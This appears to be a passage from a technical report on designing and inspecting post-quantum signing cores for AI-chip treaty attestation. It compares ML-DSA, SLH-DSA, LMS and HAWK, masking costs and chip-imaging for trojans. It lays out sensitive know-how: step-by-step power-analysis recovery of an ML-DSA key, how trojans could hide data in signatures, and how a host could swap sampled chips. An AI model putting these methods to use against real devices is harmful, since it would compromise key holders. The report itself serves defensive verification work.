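### SLH-DSA

SLH-DSA dispenses with the counter by having so many keys that the module can pick one without checking whether it has used it before:

1. The module hashes the message with a salt, and the result selects one of about 2⁶⁴ small keys, each of which can safely sign a few times.
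2. It signs the digest with that key.
3. It links the key to the public key through a stack of trees, computing only the branches it needs from a single secret seed.

At its highest security level, the compact version takes roughly three million hashes per signature, or about three seconds at a million hashes per second. The module can derive the salt from a stored secret, so it needs no fresh randomness.

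The module creates the lower branches as it needs them, and the public key doesn't fix them in advance. This is a drawback for a treaty because a trojan could fill the part of the signature from step 2 with encrypted data instead of honestly derived values, then link it to the public key in the normal way. In SLH-DSA-256s that part is about 10 kilobytes, and the receiver wouldn't need the private key to read the hidden data. The NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for any use in national security systems.

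| Scheme | Needs fresh randomness to sign | Needs a counter | Room for hidden data per signature | Can two states sign jointly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | No | No | About 1 kilobyte | Yes, with recent protocols |
| FN-DSA | Yes | No | At least the 40-byte salt | No practical protocol |
| LMS and XMSS | No | Yes | 24 or 32 bytes, or almost none with an agreed salt | Better to sign separately |
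| SLH-DSA | No | No | About 10 kilobytes | Better to sign separately |

### Joint signing

Two chips can share a Schnorr key because their contributions add up modulo *n*, and a uniformly random number plus anything else, modulo *n*, is still uniformly random. ML-DSA's *z* has to stay small and doesn't wrap around. Adding two random contributions is then like rolling two dice, which total 7 far more often than 2, and this uneven distribution leaks information about the key. Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pebble* that a joint protocol therefore has to specify the distribution of each party's share so that the total still passes the standard check. Restarts also become more frequent, because if each chip accepted one attempt in four, both would accept only one in 16.

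*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents Mithril, a scheme that lets a small group jointly produce an ML-DSA signature. Each party draws its random contribution from a high-dimensional ball, and an ordinary ML-DSA verifier accepts the result. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA up to 6 Parties* (Niot, del Pino and colleagues) gives a limit of six parties, which is more than enough for two states.

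*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2025) instead uses multi-party computation, a general way for parties to calculate with values that none of them reveals. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) has one version that relies on a secure processor and another that needs a majority of the parties to be honest. Neither version suits this case, because the two states don't trust each other's secure processors, and an honest majority would require both states to be honest.

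Kao and Chang also prove a limit on schemes that add up the parties' random contributions while producing standard signatures. With ML-DSA-65, an attacker can recover the key after about 2³⁰ signatures. A server signing 1,000 times a second would produce that many in 12 days, but a module signing once a minute would take 2,000 years, so such schemes are usable for attestation.

*Pebble*, a paper from Silence Laboratories, which sells joint signing, describes ML-DSA as the only standardised post-quantum scheme with joint signing efficient enough to deploy. NSA has not generally approved any form of joint signing. Joint signing is awkward with hash-based schemes because the hash of a sum is not the sum of the hashes, so the parties need either multi-party computation or a dealer who sees the whole key.

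If each state's core instead signed every attestation separately, using LMS with an agreed salt would leave the verifier's core almost no room to hide stolen data in its signatures.

### HAWK and the risk of young schemes

HAWK, a lattice scheme with short signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review in NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster attack on it. The search took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattices.

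The model had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that this symmetry roughly halves the number of dimensions in which an attacker must search for a short vector. For the smallest version, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its intended strength. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme a day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) had separately shown that HAWK lacks some additional security properties claimed for it, partly because its verifier barely checks public keys.

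The attack on HAWK doesn't work on ML-DSA or on lattice schemes in general, and ML-DSA rests on a better-studied problem than HAWK did. But HAWK shows how long expert review can miss a flaw that a capable model finds in days. Anthropic published its attack, whereas a state that found one on ML-DSA would probably keep it secret and use it to forge attestations. Hash functions look safer. Anthropic's other experiments, which included an attack on the obsolete hash function SHA-1, improved on earlier work by less than a factor of ten.

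#### Pairing two schemes

A hybrid signature consists of two signatures on the same message under different schemes. If the verifier requires both, a forger has to break both. ECDSA with ML-DSA is the obvious pair, and Caliptra already derives keys for each. Using both protects against a sudden break of ML-DSA and against mistakes in new code. In 2018, Dilithium's developers disclosed a software bug that repeated values within *y*, which was enough to expose the key.

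NSA does not require hybrids. It argues that products fail more often because of implementation errors than broken algorithms, so extra complexity can weaken security, and that users would later have to transition again to drop the old scheme. Hybrids also make it harder for different products to work together, but this is a minor concern for two states with one agreed protocol. Complexity is a better objection, because inspectors would have to examine two signing engines and a trojan would have two places to hide data. The ECDSA half would also become worthless once a quantum computer could break it, quite possibly while the modules were still in service.

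ML-DSA with LMS looks like a better pair for a treaty. Both resist quantum computers, they rest on unrelated assumptions, and LMS adds little beyond hashing and a counter. LMS doesn't have to sign every attestation. ML-DSA could sign one every minute, and LMS could sign a running digest of all attestations so far every two hours. Five years would take about 22,000 LMS signatures. A tree of 2¹⁵ keys would be enough, and the module could generate it in under half a minute at a million hashes per second. Someone who had broken ML-DSA could still forge attestations, but they would not match the next digest signed with LMS.

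## How much chip area do post-quantum signatures add?

Adding ML-DSA roughly doubles the area of the coprocessor that handles public-key cryptography in OpenTitan. Caliptra instead adds a separate engine more than three times the size of its elliptic-curve one. That engine would take up only about 0.01% of an 800 mm² AI accelerator, but inspectors from two rival states would have to examine all the added circuitry. OpenTitan's additions would take about 48,000 microscope images, at the rate of about 8,000 per 100 kGE estimated earlier for a 180 nm chip.

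### Two ways to add ML-DSA

Caliptra's post-quantum engine, Adams Bridge, handles ML-DSA-87 signatures and ML-KEM-1024, a key-exchange scheme that an attestation module doesn't need. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives its area as 0.1096 mm² on a 5 nm process, with 0.0860 mm² of logic and 0.0236 mm² of memory. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of the engine's designers at Microsoft, puts its area at about 3.4 times that of Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine.

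Much of that area serves to make signing fast. At 400 MHz, Adams Bridge takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds to produce an ML-DSA signature, five times faster than the elliptic-curve engine signs. In a module that signs once a minute, Adams Bridge would be idle more than 99.999% of the time.

OpenTitan extends its existing coprocessor, which already runs RSA and ECDSA. lowRISC, the non-profit company that looks after OpenTitan, estimates the additions for an open 45 nm process:

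| Addition | Area (kGE) | Increase over the old coprocessor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction memory, from 8 to 16 KiB | 50 | 8% |
| Data memory, from 4 to 32 KiB | 440 | 72% |
| Direct connection to the chip's hash engine | 35 | 6% |
| Instructions that process eight numbers at once | 23 | 4% |
| Masking accelerator | 57 | 9% |
| Total | About 604 | 99% |

Memory makes up about 80% of the total. lowRISC calls the memory figures rough, and they indeed show a kilobyte of data memory taking more than twice the area of a kilobyte of instruction memory.

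Some of the added logic offsets its own area by reducing the memory needed. The new instructions take up 23 kGE but save about 160 kGE of memory, because programs get shorter and numbers pack more tightly. The connection to the hash engine saves about as much area in instruction memory as it takes up.

The list leaves out the hash engine because OpenTitan already has one, but a module designed from scratch would have to add it. A commercial example, PQShield's *PQPlatform-Hash* (2024), takes up 38 kGE, or 145 kGE with protection against power analysis.

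*Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* describes an earlier research design that increased the coprocessor's cell count by less than 12% and the whole chip's by less than 2%. These figures count only logic cells in a design without masking, whereas lowRISC's 99% includes the memory and the masking hardware, so a state that budgeted for the 12% would allow far too little area.

### Why ML-DSA needs so much working memory

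An ECDSA private key on a 256-bit curve is 32 bytes long, and signing involves only a few numbers of that size. ML-DSA works with polynomials, each a list of 256 numbers of up to 23 bits. If each number occupies a 32-bit word, one polynomial takes 1 KiB.

In ML-DSA-87, the public table *A* has eight rows and seven columns of polynomials, which take 56 KiB at 1 KiB each. The secret list *y* takes 7 KiB, *w* takes 8, and the two halves of the private key, *s*₁ and *s*₂, take 7 and 8. That comes to 86 KiB before counting intermediate results. lowRISC cites 113 KiB for a straightforward version without masking. Its own version needs 164 KiB because masking requires two copies of many secret values.

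lowRISC got this below 32 KiB in four ways:

- The coprocessor regenerates *A* from a short public seed during each signing attempt instead of storing it.
- It regenerates *y* twice per attempt, for the same reason.
- It packs numbers into 24 bits instead of 32, which saves a quarter of the space.
- It reuses the space of any value it no longer needs.

The first two use less memory but run more slowly. A slow module without masking could use even less memory. lowRISC cites a version that needs 8.1 KiB, not counting the keys.

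Adams Bridge has 57 KB of memory, but memory makes up only about a fifth of its area. Adams Bridge does the masked calculations in dedicated circuits, while OpenTitan needs less logic because it runs most of them as software on one circuit. Caliptra stores a 32-byte seed in its key vault and recomputes the 4,896-byte private key, which would not fit in one of the vault's 64-byte slots, before each signature.

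### Why masking costs more for lattices

Masking protects the key from a host that measures the module's power use or emissions. It splits each secret into random shares, so measuring one share reveals nothing about the secret.

Elliptic-curve signatures can be protected with much less added chip area. Most of the computation in ECDSA signing goes into computing *kG* from the signing nonce *k*. Adding *G* to itself *n* times gives zero, so the chip can add a random multiple of *n* to *k* without changing the answer. With the toy values *n* = 23 and *k* = 5, it could compute 74*G* instead of 5*G*, because 74 = 5 + 3·23. The same circuit can handle the slightly longer number. According to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, protecting Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine makes it take 1.5 times as long but adds negligible area.

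ML-DSA has no single step that a designer can protect this way. *Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025), a talk at a hardware security conference, estimates that a designer needs a dozen different masked building blocks. Some need relatively little extra computation. For example, because *A* is public, the chip can split *y* into two shares that add up to it and multiply each by *A* without ever combining them, which only doubles the work.

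Shares become harder to work with when the chip has to hash a secret or compare it with a limit. Lattice arithmetic suits shares that add up to the secret, while hashing suits shares that give the secret when XORed. For example, 12 and 5 are XOR shares of 9, because 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001 in binary, but they add up to 17. The chip has to convert one kind of share into the other without reconstructing the secret.

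Conversion requires a masked adder, which needs many masked AND gates. Suppose the chip has to compute *a* AND *b*, where *a* = *a*₀ ⊕ *a*₁ and *b* = *b*₀ ⊕ *b*₁. It takes a fresh random bit *r* and computes two output shares, working from left to right:

(*a*₀ AND *b*₀) ⊕ *r* ⊕ (*a*₀ AND *b*₁)

(*a*₁ AND *b*₀) ⊕ *r* ⊕ (*a*₁ AND *b*₁)

Masking an AND gate, which splits each input into shares, replaces one gate with eight. It also requires a random bit and registers that stop the shares from mixing partway through. *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design*, an Electronic Design article by lowRISC engineers, says that a masked AND gate can be 10 to 20 times larger than a plain one.

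#### What 57 kGE of masking hardware buys

lowRISC first tried masking ML-DSA-65 entirely in software. Signing went from 4.5 million clock cycles to 107 million. Nearly all the extra time went into two steps, extracting the leading digits of *w* and checking that the numbers in a candidate signature are small enough. The chip has to do that check on masked values, since a rejected candidate could reveal the key.

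About 89% of the extra time went into conversions and masked additions, so one small circuit can speed up most of the work. lowRISC expects its 57 kGE accelerator to make masked signing about 80 times faster, at roughly 1.2 million cycles. That comparison is somewhat imprecise, because lowRISC elsewhere says a single signing attempt takes 1.2 million cycles, and ML-DSA-87 needs 3.85 attempts on average. lowRISC reports that a later version takes about 800,000 cycles per attempt, which works out to an average of 31 milliseconds per signature at 100 MHz.

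The accelerator is probably worth keeping in a treaty module. The module could manage without it, since the 107 million cycles take just over a second at 100 MHz. But leaving it out would shrink the extended coprocessor by only about 5%, and inspectors would have to check more masked software in its place. The accelerator is also the only part of the masking that lowRISC has formally verified. lowRISC has not yet hardened the signing program against fault injection or measured the complete program for leaks.

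### The sixfold overhead

Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report that masking costs Adams Bridge six times the area and 37% more signing time. An earlier edition of the specification, which covered only ML-DSA, has the figures behind this. CHIPS Alliance listed the following areas at 5 nm:

| Part | Unmasked (mm²) | Masked (mm²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.0146 | 0.0921 | 6.3 |
| Memory | 0.0220 | 0.0220 | 1.0 |
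| Whole engine | 0.0366 | 0.114 | 3.1 |

The logic grows sixfold and the whole engine about threefold, so the designers' figure appears to refer to logic alone.

*ML-DSA-OSH* (Norga, Kundu and Verbauwhede, 2026), which compares published ML-DSA designs, also uses the unmasked figure. It lists Adams Bridge at 0.0366 mm², with the unmasked version's timings, but the finished product takes up three times that area.

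If the ratio of 3.4 applies to the current engine, Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine measures about 0.032 mm². The unmasked ML-DSA engine is only slightly larger, so most of the extra area comes from protecting the lattice arithmetic rather than the arithmetic itself.

#### Making it cheaper

The current engine is slightly smaller than the earlier one even though it also handles ML-KEM. One reason is a change in modular reduction, the step that takes the product of two 23-bit numbers, which can be up to 46 bits long, and finds its remainder modulo *q* = 8,380,417. Because *q* equals 2²³ − 2¹³ + 1, the first version could cut the product into pieces and add or subtract them. This is very efficient without masking, but picking out individual bits of a masked number requires conversions. Version 2.1 avoids these conversions by using Barrett reduction.

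*Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes a further saving. (This is Merve Karabulut, not the Emre Karabulut who helped design Adams Bridge.) On a reprogrammable chip, its masked reduction unit uses 86.7% fewer lookup tables and 94.5% fewer flip-flops than Caliptra's and runs 12.1 times faster. Tests found no leak in over a million measurements. The percentages apply only to the reduction unit, and some of the saving may overlap with the change in version 2.1. Even so, the sixfold overhead seems to be due more to an early design than to ML-DSA itself.

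### Why the published counts disagree

Saarinen used the area of the earlier masked Adams Bridge to estimate its size at about 3 million gate equivalents (GE). This is nearly twice the 1.64 million gates that Bryankel's post for Microsoft gives for all of Caliptra 2.1. Saarinen's estimate includes memory, which Bryankel's count excludes, but removing it still leaves about 2.4 million GE for one engine. The later reduction in area is much too small to account for the remaining difference.

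The most likely explanation is that the two are counting different things. A gate equivalent is a unit of area, but synthesis software often reports the number of cells, and a flip-flop cell can be several times as large as an inverter cell. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026), for example, counts 1,169,444 cells in the masked modules of Adams Bridge alone. A treaty that limited the size of a core would need to define the unit and specify whether memory counts.

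Saarinen also says that other secure ML-DSA modules are only 10% to 30% as large as Adams Bridge, which would make them 300 to 900 kGE. Saarinen has worked for PQShield, which sells competing hardware, but lowRISC's estimate for OpenTitan suggests that the range is about right.

Counts of lookup tables, the basic blocks of reprogrammable chips, show a similar pattern. Saarinen gives about 335,000 for the masked Adams Bridge. Norga and colleagues needed 54,942 for an unmasked design that handles all three sizes of ML-DSA. The smallest design in their comparison, which implements the draft scheme's equivalent of ML-DSA-87, needs 13,975. These counts show only the rough scale because they omit the ready-made multipliers and memory blocks that reprogrammable chips also have.

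### Attacks on Adams Bridge

The case for paying for masking rests partly on an attack from 2025. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, recovered parts of the private key from an early version of Adams Bridge that had no masking. They loaded the published design onto a reprogrammable chip and proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the chip's power use while it signed 10,000 known messages.
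2. They looked at the moment when the chip multiplies the secret *s*₁ by *c*, which anyone can compute from the signature. The chip first transforms both so that it can multiply them one number at a time.
3. For one secret number, they tried all 8.4 million possible values. For each value, they predicted how many bits would change in the register that holds the product.
4. They kept the value whose predictions best matched the measured power.

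Several values can fit the first register almost equally well, so the attack repeats the comparison on a later register to eliminate false matches. An attacker can reuse the same recordings for each of the 1,792 numbers in *s*₁, and *s*₁ is enough to work out the rest of the key.

Caliptra clears the engine's registers after each operation so that no secrets remain. This made the attack easier, because the attacker knows that the register starts at zero and doesn't have to guess its previous contents.

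Karabulut and Azarderakhsh suggest that mixing fresh randomness into each signature would make the attack much less effective. The randomness would probably help less than they expect, because each finished signature still reveals the *c* that the chip used.

10,000 signatures is not many for a treaty host to collect. A module that attests once a minute produces that many in a week, so the host could record them during normal operation, and the module would keep working. An accelerator in a data centre would be noisier than a test board, which might considerably raise the number of signatures needed, but the host would have years to record them.

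#### Is the masked version safe?

Designers usually look for leaks by comparing power recordings made with a fixed input to recordings made with random inputs. A test score above 4.5 means that the average power differs by more than chance would explain, so the design is leaking. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut's design stayed within that limit after a million recordings. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking removed first-order leakage, the kind visible in simple averages, from "critical datapaths".

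Saarinen simulated a complete signature in the May 2025 version and got scores as high as 185 from 11,000 runs. The highest came near the start, when the engine unpacks the private key without masking it. Key generation is also unprotected. Saarinen's result is compatible with the designers' result, because their slides show tests of the multiplication and the inverse transform that follows, whereas Saarinen's worst leak is in the key unpacking.

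The sixfold overhead covers only partial masking. Adams Bridge masks the multiplication and the first of eight layers in the inverse transform, but only shuffles the order of the steps in the other seven. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) reports that the published circuit has only 64 possible orders for each layer, whereas a full shuffle of 64 steps would have about 2²⁹⁶.

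The designers argue that an attacker on the unmasked layers would have to guess two 23-bit numbers together, which gives 2⁴⁶ combinations. Iskander and Kirah reply that an attacker could instead combine small clues from many steps. They also ran a simulated leakage test on the part of the engine that contains the masked layer. That part failed, though they had earlier reported a pass. The test also covers an unmasked layer, so the failure doesn't prove that the masking is faulty.

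Nobody in these studies has recovered a key from the masked engine. Saarinen stresses that a leak doesn't necessarily allow key recovery, and thinks Adams Bridge may be safe in practice because it handles so many bits at once that each recording reveals little about any one of them. If so, its size and speed help protect it, and a smaller, slower core would need more thorough masking.

Thorough masking is also hard to verify in a design this large. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* describes a tool that checks whether shares can mix. The tool timed out after five hours on the two largest ML-DSA modules, one of which has 789,158 cells. OpenTitan's masking accelerator is small enough that lowRISC could verify it, and a design like that seems a better model for two states that need to agree.

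### Engines that only hash

Hash-based signatures avoid lattice arithmetic. In *Accelerating SLH-DSA by Two Orders of Magnitude with a Single Hash Unit*, Saarinen reports that SLotH, an open-source engine for SLH-DSA, ranges from 63 kGE for the smallest parameters to 155 kGE for all twelve parameter sets. A masked version of the hash function Keccak adds 130 kGE.

| Design | What it does | Masked? | Area (kGE) |
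|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan's additions | ML-DSA-87, using an existing hash engine | Yes | 604 |
| SLotH, smallest version | SLH-DSA, lowest security level | No | 63 |
| SLotH, full version | SLH-DSA, all parameter sets | No | 155 |
| SLotH, full version with masked Keccak | SLH-DSA, all parameter sets | Yes | 285 |
| PQShield's hash engine | Hashing only | No / Yes | 38 / 145 |

Hash-based engines are also small on reprogrammable chips. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) cites an SLH-DSA engine that uses 10,800 lookup tables at the lowest security level.

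The tradeoff is slower signing. SLotH needs 4.9 million cycles to sign with one of the fastest parameter sets, or about 47 cycles per hash. At that rate, the compact parameter set at the highest security level would take about 150 million cycles, or 1.5 seconds at 100 MHz, which is still fast enough for attestation.

Hash-based signatures still need masking. A single signature at that level uses the secret seed almost 500,000 times, so one recording gives an attacker that many chances to observe it. Saarinen showed experimentally that an unprotected version leaks the seed quickly. But the protected version needs only one kind of share, and most of the hashing starts from values less sensitive than the seed. SLotH masks only the steps that use the seed and the hash chains that follow directly from it. Saarinen tested the protected unit with 100,000 recordings.

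LMS needs even less area than SLH-DSA because signing takes far fewer hashes. A hash engine, a small controller and the counter should be enough, so the area would probably be close to PQShield's 145 kGE with masking. If the module also uses ML-DSA, it already has a Keccak engine, which LMS can share because NIST allows LMS to use Keccak. Adding LMS to ML-DSA would therefore require little more than some code and the fuses for the counter.

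Mirath, a new signature scheme that relies on neither lattices nor hash functions alone, also looks smaller. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues, 2026) presents a 22 nm design with 58% less cell area than an SLH-DSA chip made on the same process, and it signs 17.8 times faster. However, NIST dropped Mirath from its competition because it resembled other candidates, and what happened to HAWK is a good reason not to base a treaty on a young scheme.

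Checking signatures takes much less chip area than making them. PQSecure (2026), another vendor, advertises an engine of under 35 kGE, including hashing, that only verifies ML-DSA-87 signatures. Verification involves no secret, so it needs no masking. A verify-only engine suits the parts of a treaty system that check firmware or monitor the module's output, such as the host's checker on the outgoing wire.

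### Could a guarded enclosure replace masking?

If the module sits in an enclosure that destroys its keys when someone breaks in, the host can't put a probe on it, so the design could omit masking. That would shrink the earlier Adams Bridge by two-thirds. OpenTitan could drop the 57 kGE accelerator and probably a good part of the 440 kGE of data memory, since it would no longer store secrets twice.

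The enclosure would then have to stop the host from measuring the current it supplies as well as from drilling in. The module could charge a capacitor, disconnect from the supply, sign, and drain the capacitor to a fixed level before recharging. The host would then see nearly the same current pattern each time. But both states would have to trust that circuit, and a saboteur could weaken it by changing a single switch.

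The host also runs its own software inside the enclosure, on the accelerator. Large processors contain sensors that monitor their supply voltage. If the module shares that supply, the host's software might be able to record the module's power use without touching the enclosure wall. An unmasked module therefore needs its own isolated supply and should preferably be on a separate chip, even though a separate chip is easier to remove from the accelerator it measures.

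Omitting masking also makes a break-in more damaging. A host that got inside the enclosure without triggering its tamper response could extract an unmasked key in about a week and leave the module running, whereas reading the fuses with an ion beam would destroy the chip.

However, masking does little if the chip's maker is allied with the host. Masking needs fresh random bits for every signature, so a maker who has rigged the random number generator can predict the masks and tell the host how to remove them. This restores the dependence on the generator that deterministic signing was supposed to end. Masking also multiplies the amount of logic that inspectors would have to check for doping trojans.

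The states could reduce the risk without adding chip area by changing keys often. If the module derives a new attestation key every day, the host gets only 1,440 signatures from each key, far fewer than the 10,000 that the attack on Adams Bridge needed. The identity key that certifies the daily keys would sign about 1,800 times in five years. However, a better attack might need fewer recordings. Also, if an engine recomputes its key from the same seed before every signature, as Caliptra's does, the host can average all of a day's recordings of that step. An unmasked core should therefore compute each day's key once and keep it in memory, which takes about 5 KB for ML-DSA-87.

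## What can inspectors check on a finished core?

However small the core is, the two states still have to check that the finished chips match the agreed design. Inspectors can compare a signing engine with its layout and run it on test inputs. An entropy source is harder to check because it has no correct output to compare against, and nothing on a chip shows whether its maker kept a copy of the secret.

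### One part at a time

**Signing engine.** Inspectors can load known keys into a deterministic engine and check its signatures. But Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of chip supply chains, notes that tests give complete assurance only if they cover every possible sequence of inputs, which is infeasible for a modern chip.

Inspectors therefore also have to compare the chip with its published design, in three steps:

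1. Software called an equivalence checker proves that the list of logic gates behaves like the designers' source code.
2. A similar tool compares the gates with the layout, the drawing from which the factory makes its masks.
3. Inspectors photograph the chip and compare it with the layout.

Open-source tools exist for step 1, but Hensoldt Cyber lists only commercial ones for step 2, so the states would have to trust a company's program or write their own. Step 1 can also miss sabotage. Suppose a controller stores its state in two bits and uses only 00, 01 and 10. If the source code doesn't define what happens in 11, the gates can do anything there, including sending out the key, and the checker may still report a match. Designers can prevent this by defining what the controller does in all four states.

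Stockebrand (2014) argues in *Auditable Real Random Number Generator Hardware* that inspectors cannot test an entropy source by comparing its outputs with expected values, because a noise circuit has no input and every output should be equally likely. They need a physical model that predicts how the raw noise behaves, and measurements to test the model. For example, theory predicts that the circuit in Betrusted's *Avalanche Noise Source Design* gets quieter as it warms up, and its designers measured noise about 50% stronger at 0 °C and about 50% weaker at 80 °C. bunnie studios' *Monitoring the Health of Precursor's TRNGs* reports that the designers also collect raw output for months at a time, and that each type of source needs its own health test.

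A physical unclonable function (PUF) gives a different response on every chip by design, so inspectors have no reference chip to compare it with. They have to rely on imaging the layout, because a fake PUF can pass the usual statistical tests.

Imaging can't show whether someone has copied the chip's stored secret, because copying leaves no mark on the chip. Flashbots says a compromised key "is not necessarily detectable", so the states can only watch how the chip gets its secret.

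### Finding trojans with a microscope

The best evidence on imaging comes from Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), who searched four complete chips for changes in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They assumed an honest designer and a dishonest factory. One of them, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for doctoral research, so the team had the layouts. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023), which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout.

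Moos's side made ten changes per chip at random positions, or 40 among 3.4 million cells. In four of the ten, the chip had a logic cell where the altered layout showed only filler. In the other six, it had a different logic cell from the one in the layout. The searchers did not know what had changed or where. They worked as follows:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
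2. They photographed this layer with an electron microscope and aligned the pictures with the layout.
3. Where the layout showed filler, they looked for vias, the small metal contacts that only logic cells have.
4. They compared every logic cell with a reference picture of the same type.

| Process | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
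| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with about one false alarm per 6,600 cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row, so a clean room would help. Inspectors could also compare two chips because, unlike dust, a trojan in the masks appears at the same place on both.

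Random changes are probably easier to find than real sabotage, since a saboteur would pick replacement cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures using the exact positions of the vias, averaged over 50 examples of each cell type. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to over 5,000, because bright spots in the pictures looked like vias.

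The method still can't distinguish cells whose vias match exactly, but leaving those cells out of the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013%.

Both teams looked only at the cells, so they would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. Taking a chip apart layer by layer covers the wiring too, but Hensoldt Cyber warns that this can take months for a complex chip.

#### Finer processes

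A core inside a current AI accelerator would have features much smaller than 28 nm. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels needed to image the same area. Dorschel and colleagues also expect cells to look even more alike on finer processes.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* suggests that it is hard to design a chip layout that leaves no room for a saboteur to add a trojan. Four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to secure layouts for a 7 nm process, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

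X-rays may eventually make inspection much easier. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports imaging an advanced chip at 4 nm resolution without destroying it. If this worked on whole cores, inspectors could check every module and still put it into service. The team's earlier work used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that few sites have. Inspectors should scan modules before secrets are loaded, in case the images show the fuses that store them.

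### How many chips to destroy

If a trojan is in the masks, every chip made from them has it, so inspectors need only one chip to find it. They need a larger sample if someone has altered only some of the chips, for instance by using a second set of masks for one batch.

If a fraction *a* of the chips is altered and inspectors take *n* at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about

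(1 − *a*)^*n*

For *a* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The size of the whole stock hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. But the result depends heavily on how many chips are altered. For a stock of 10,000 modules:

| Altered modules | Chance that 300 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 29 |
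| 100 | 5% | About 300 |
| 10 | 74% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices. With 100 altered devices, the chance is under 10%.

According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking rules on AI development takes a large number of compromised chips, but a single compromised device may be enough to leak a powerful model. Inspecting a sample of modules therefore works fairly well for a verifier worried about a hidden training run, but does little for a host worried that one module will leak its model.

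Imaging 300 chips like the 28 nm one, at 36 hours each, would take one microscope 450 days, or ten microscopes about six weeks. Someone would also have to resolve 108,000 false alarms, at 360 per chip. If the core is part of the accelerator, the states would lose 300 accelerators too.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they had an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, they would miss every altered chip in 300 samples 22% of the time instead of 5%. In practice the chances are not independent. If a saboteur swaps two cells that look identical, inspectors will miss the swap however many samples they take.

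#### Swapping chips after the draw

Sampling fails if the host can replace modules between the draw and the inspection. With 100 altered modules in 10,000, a sample of 300 contains three on average. A host that knows which modules are altered and can replace up to five of those in the sample with clean ones escapes detection about 92% of the time. If it can replace any number, it always escapes detection.

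Inspectors should draw the sample on the spot and take the modules away immediately. They can also challenge each module before removing it and compare its key with the shared register, which exposes a clean spare with the wrong key. This check doesn't replace quick collection, because a maker allied with the host could load the same secret into an altered module and a clean spare. Taking the main sample before delivery, from a store that neither state can enter alone, is better still.

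Inspectors should sample every batch throughout production. Stockebrand describes a maker who ships clean devices first, when buyers examine them most closely, and altered ones later. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody can arrange to receive an altered batch. If a maker altered 100 of 20,000 modules and the modules were divided equally at random between the two states, the state looking for altered modules would receive about 50 of them.

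*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on secure hardware, describes a similar scheme. The maker registers every chip, a public random value selects the sample, and another draw distributes the rest. The notes raise three problems that two states would also face:

- A buyer who inspects its own sample convinces nobody else, because it may be working with the maker.
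- An inspector can claim to have found a trojan in a chip that no longer exists. Both states should therefore do the imaging together.
- A dismantled chip can't prove its identity, because its key is gone. The inspectors would have to challenge it first and keep it in joint custody afterwards.

Another proposal in the notes is to plant altered chips to test the inspectors' work, but the maker would have to produce those chips, which creates a new risk. The states could use Moos's trick and give the inspectors altered layouts instead.

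### Would a different kind of chip be easier to check?

#### An older process

Larger features are easier to photograph, and in the imaging study the first method missed nothing at 40 nm or above. An older process can also make a reference easier to get. Flashbots explains that factories usually forbid customers from publishing layouts because they reveal details of the manufacturing process. The most advanced process it lists with openly published design files is 130 nm.

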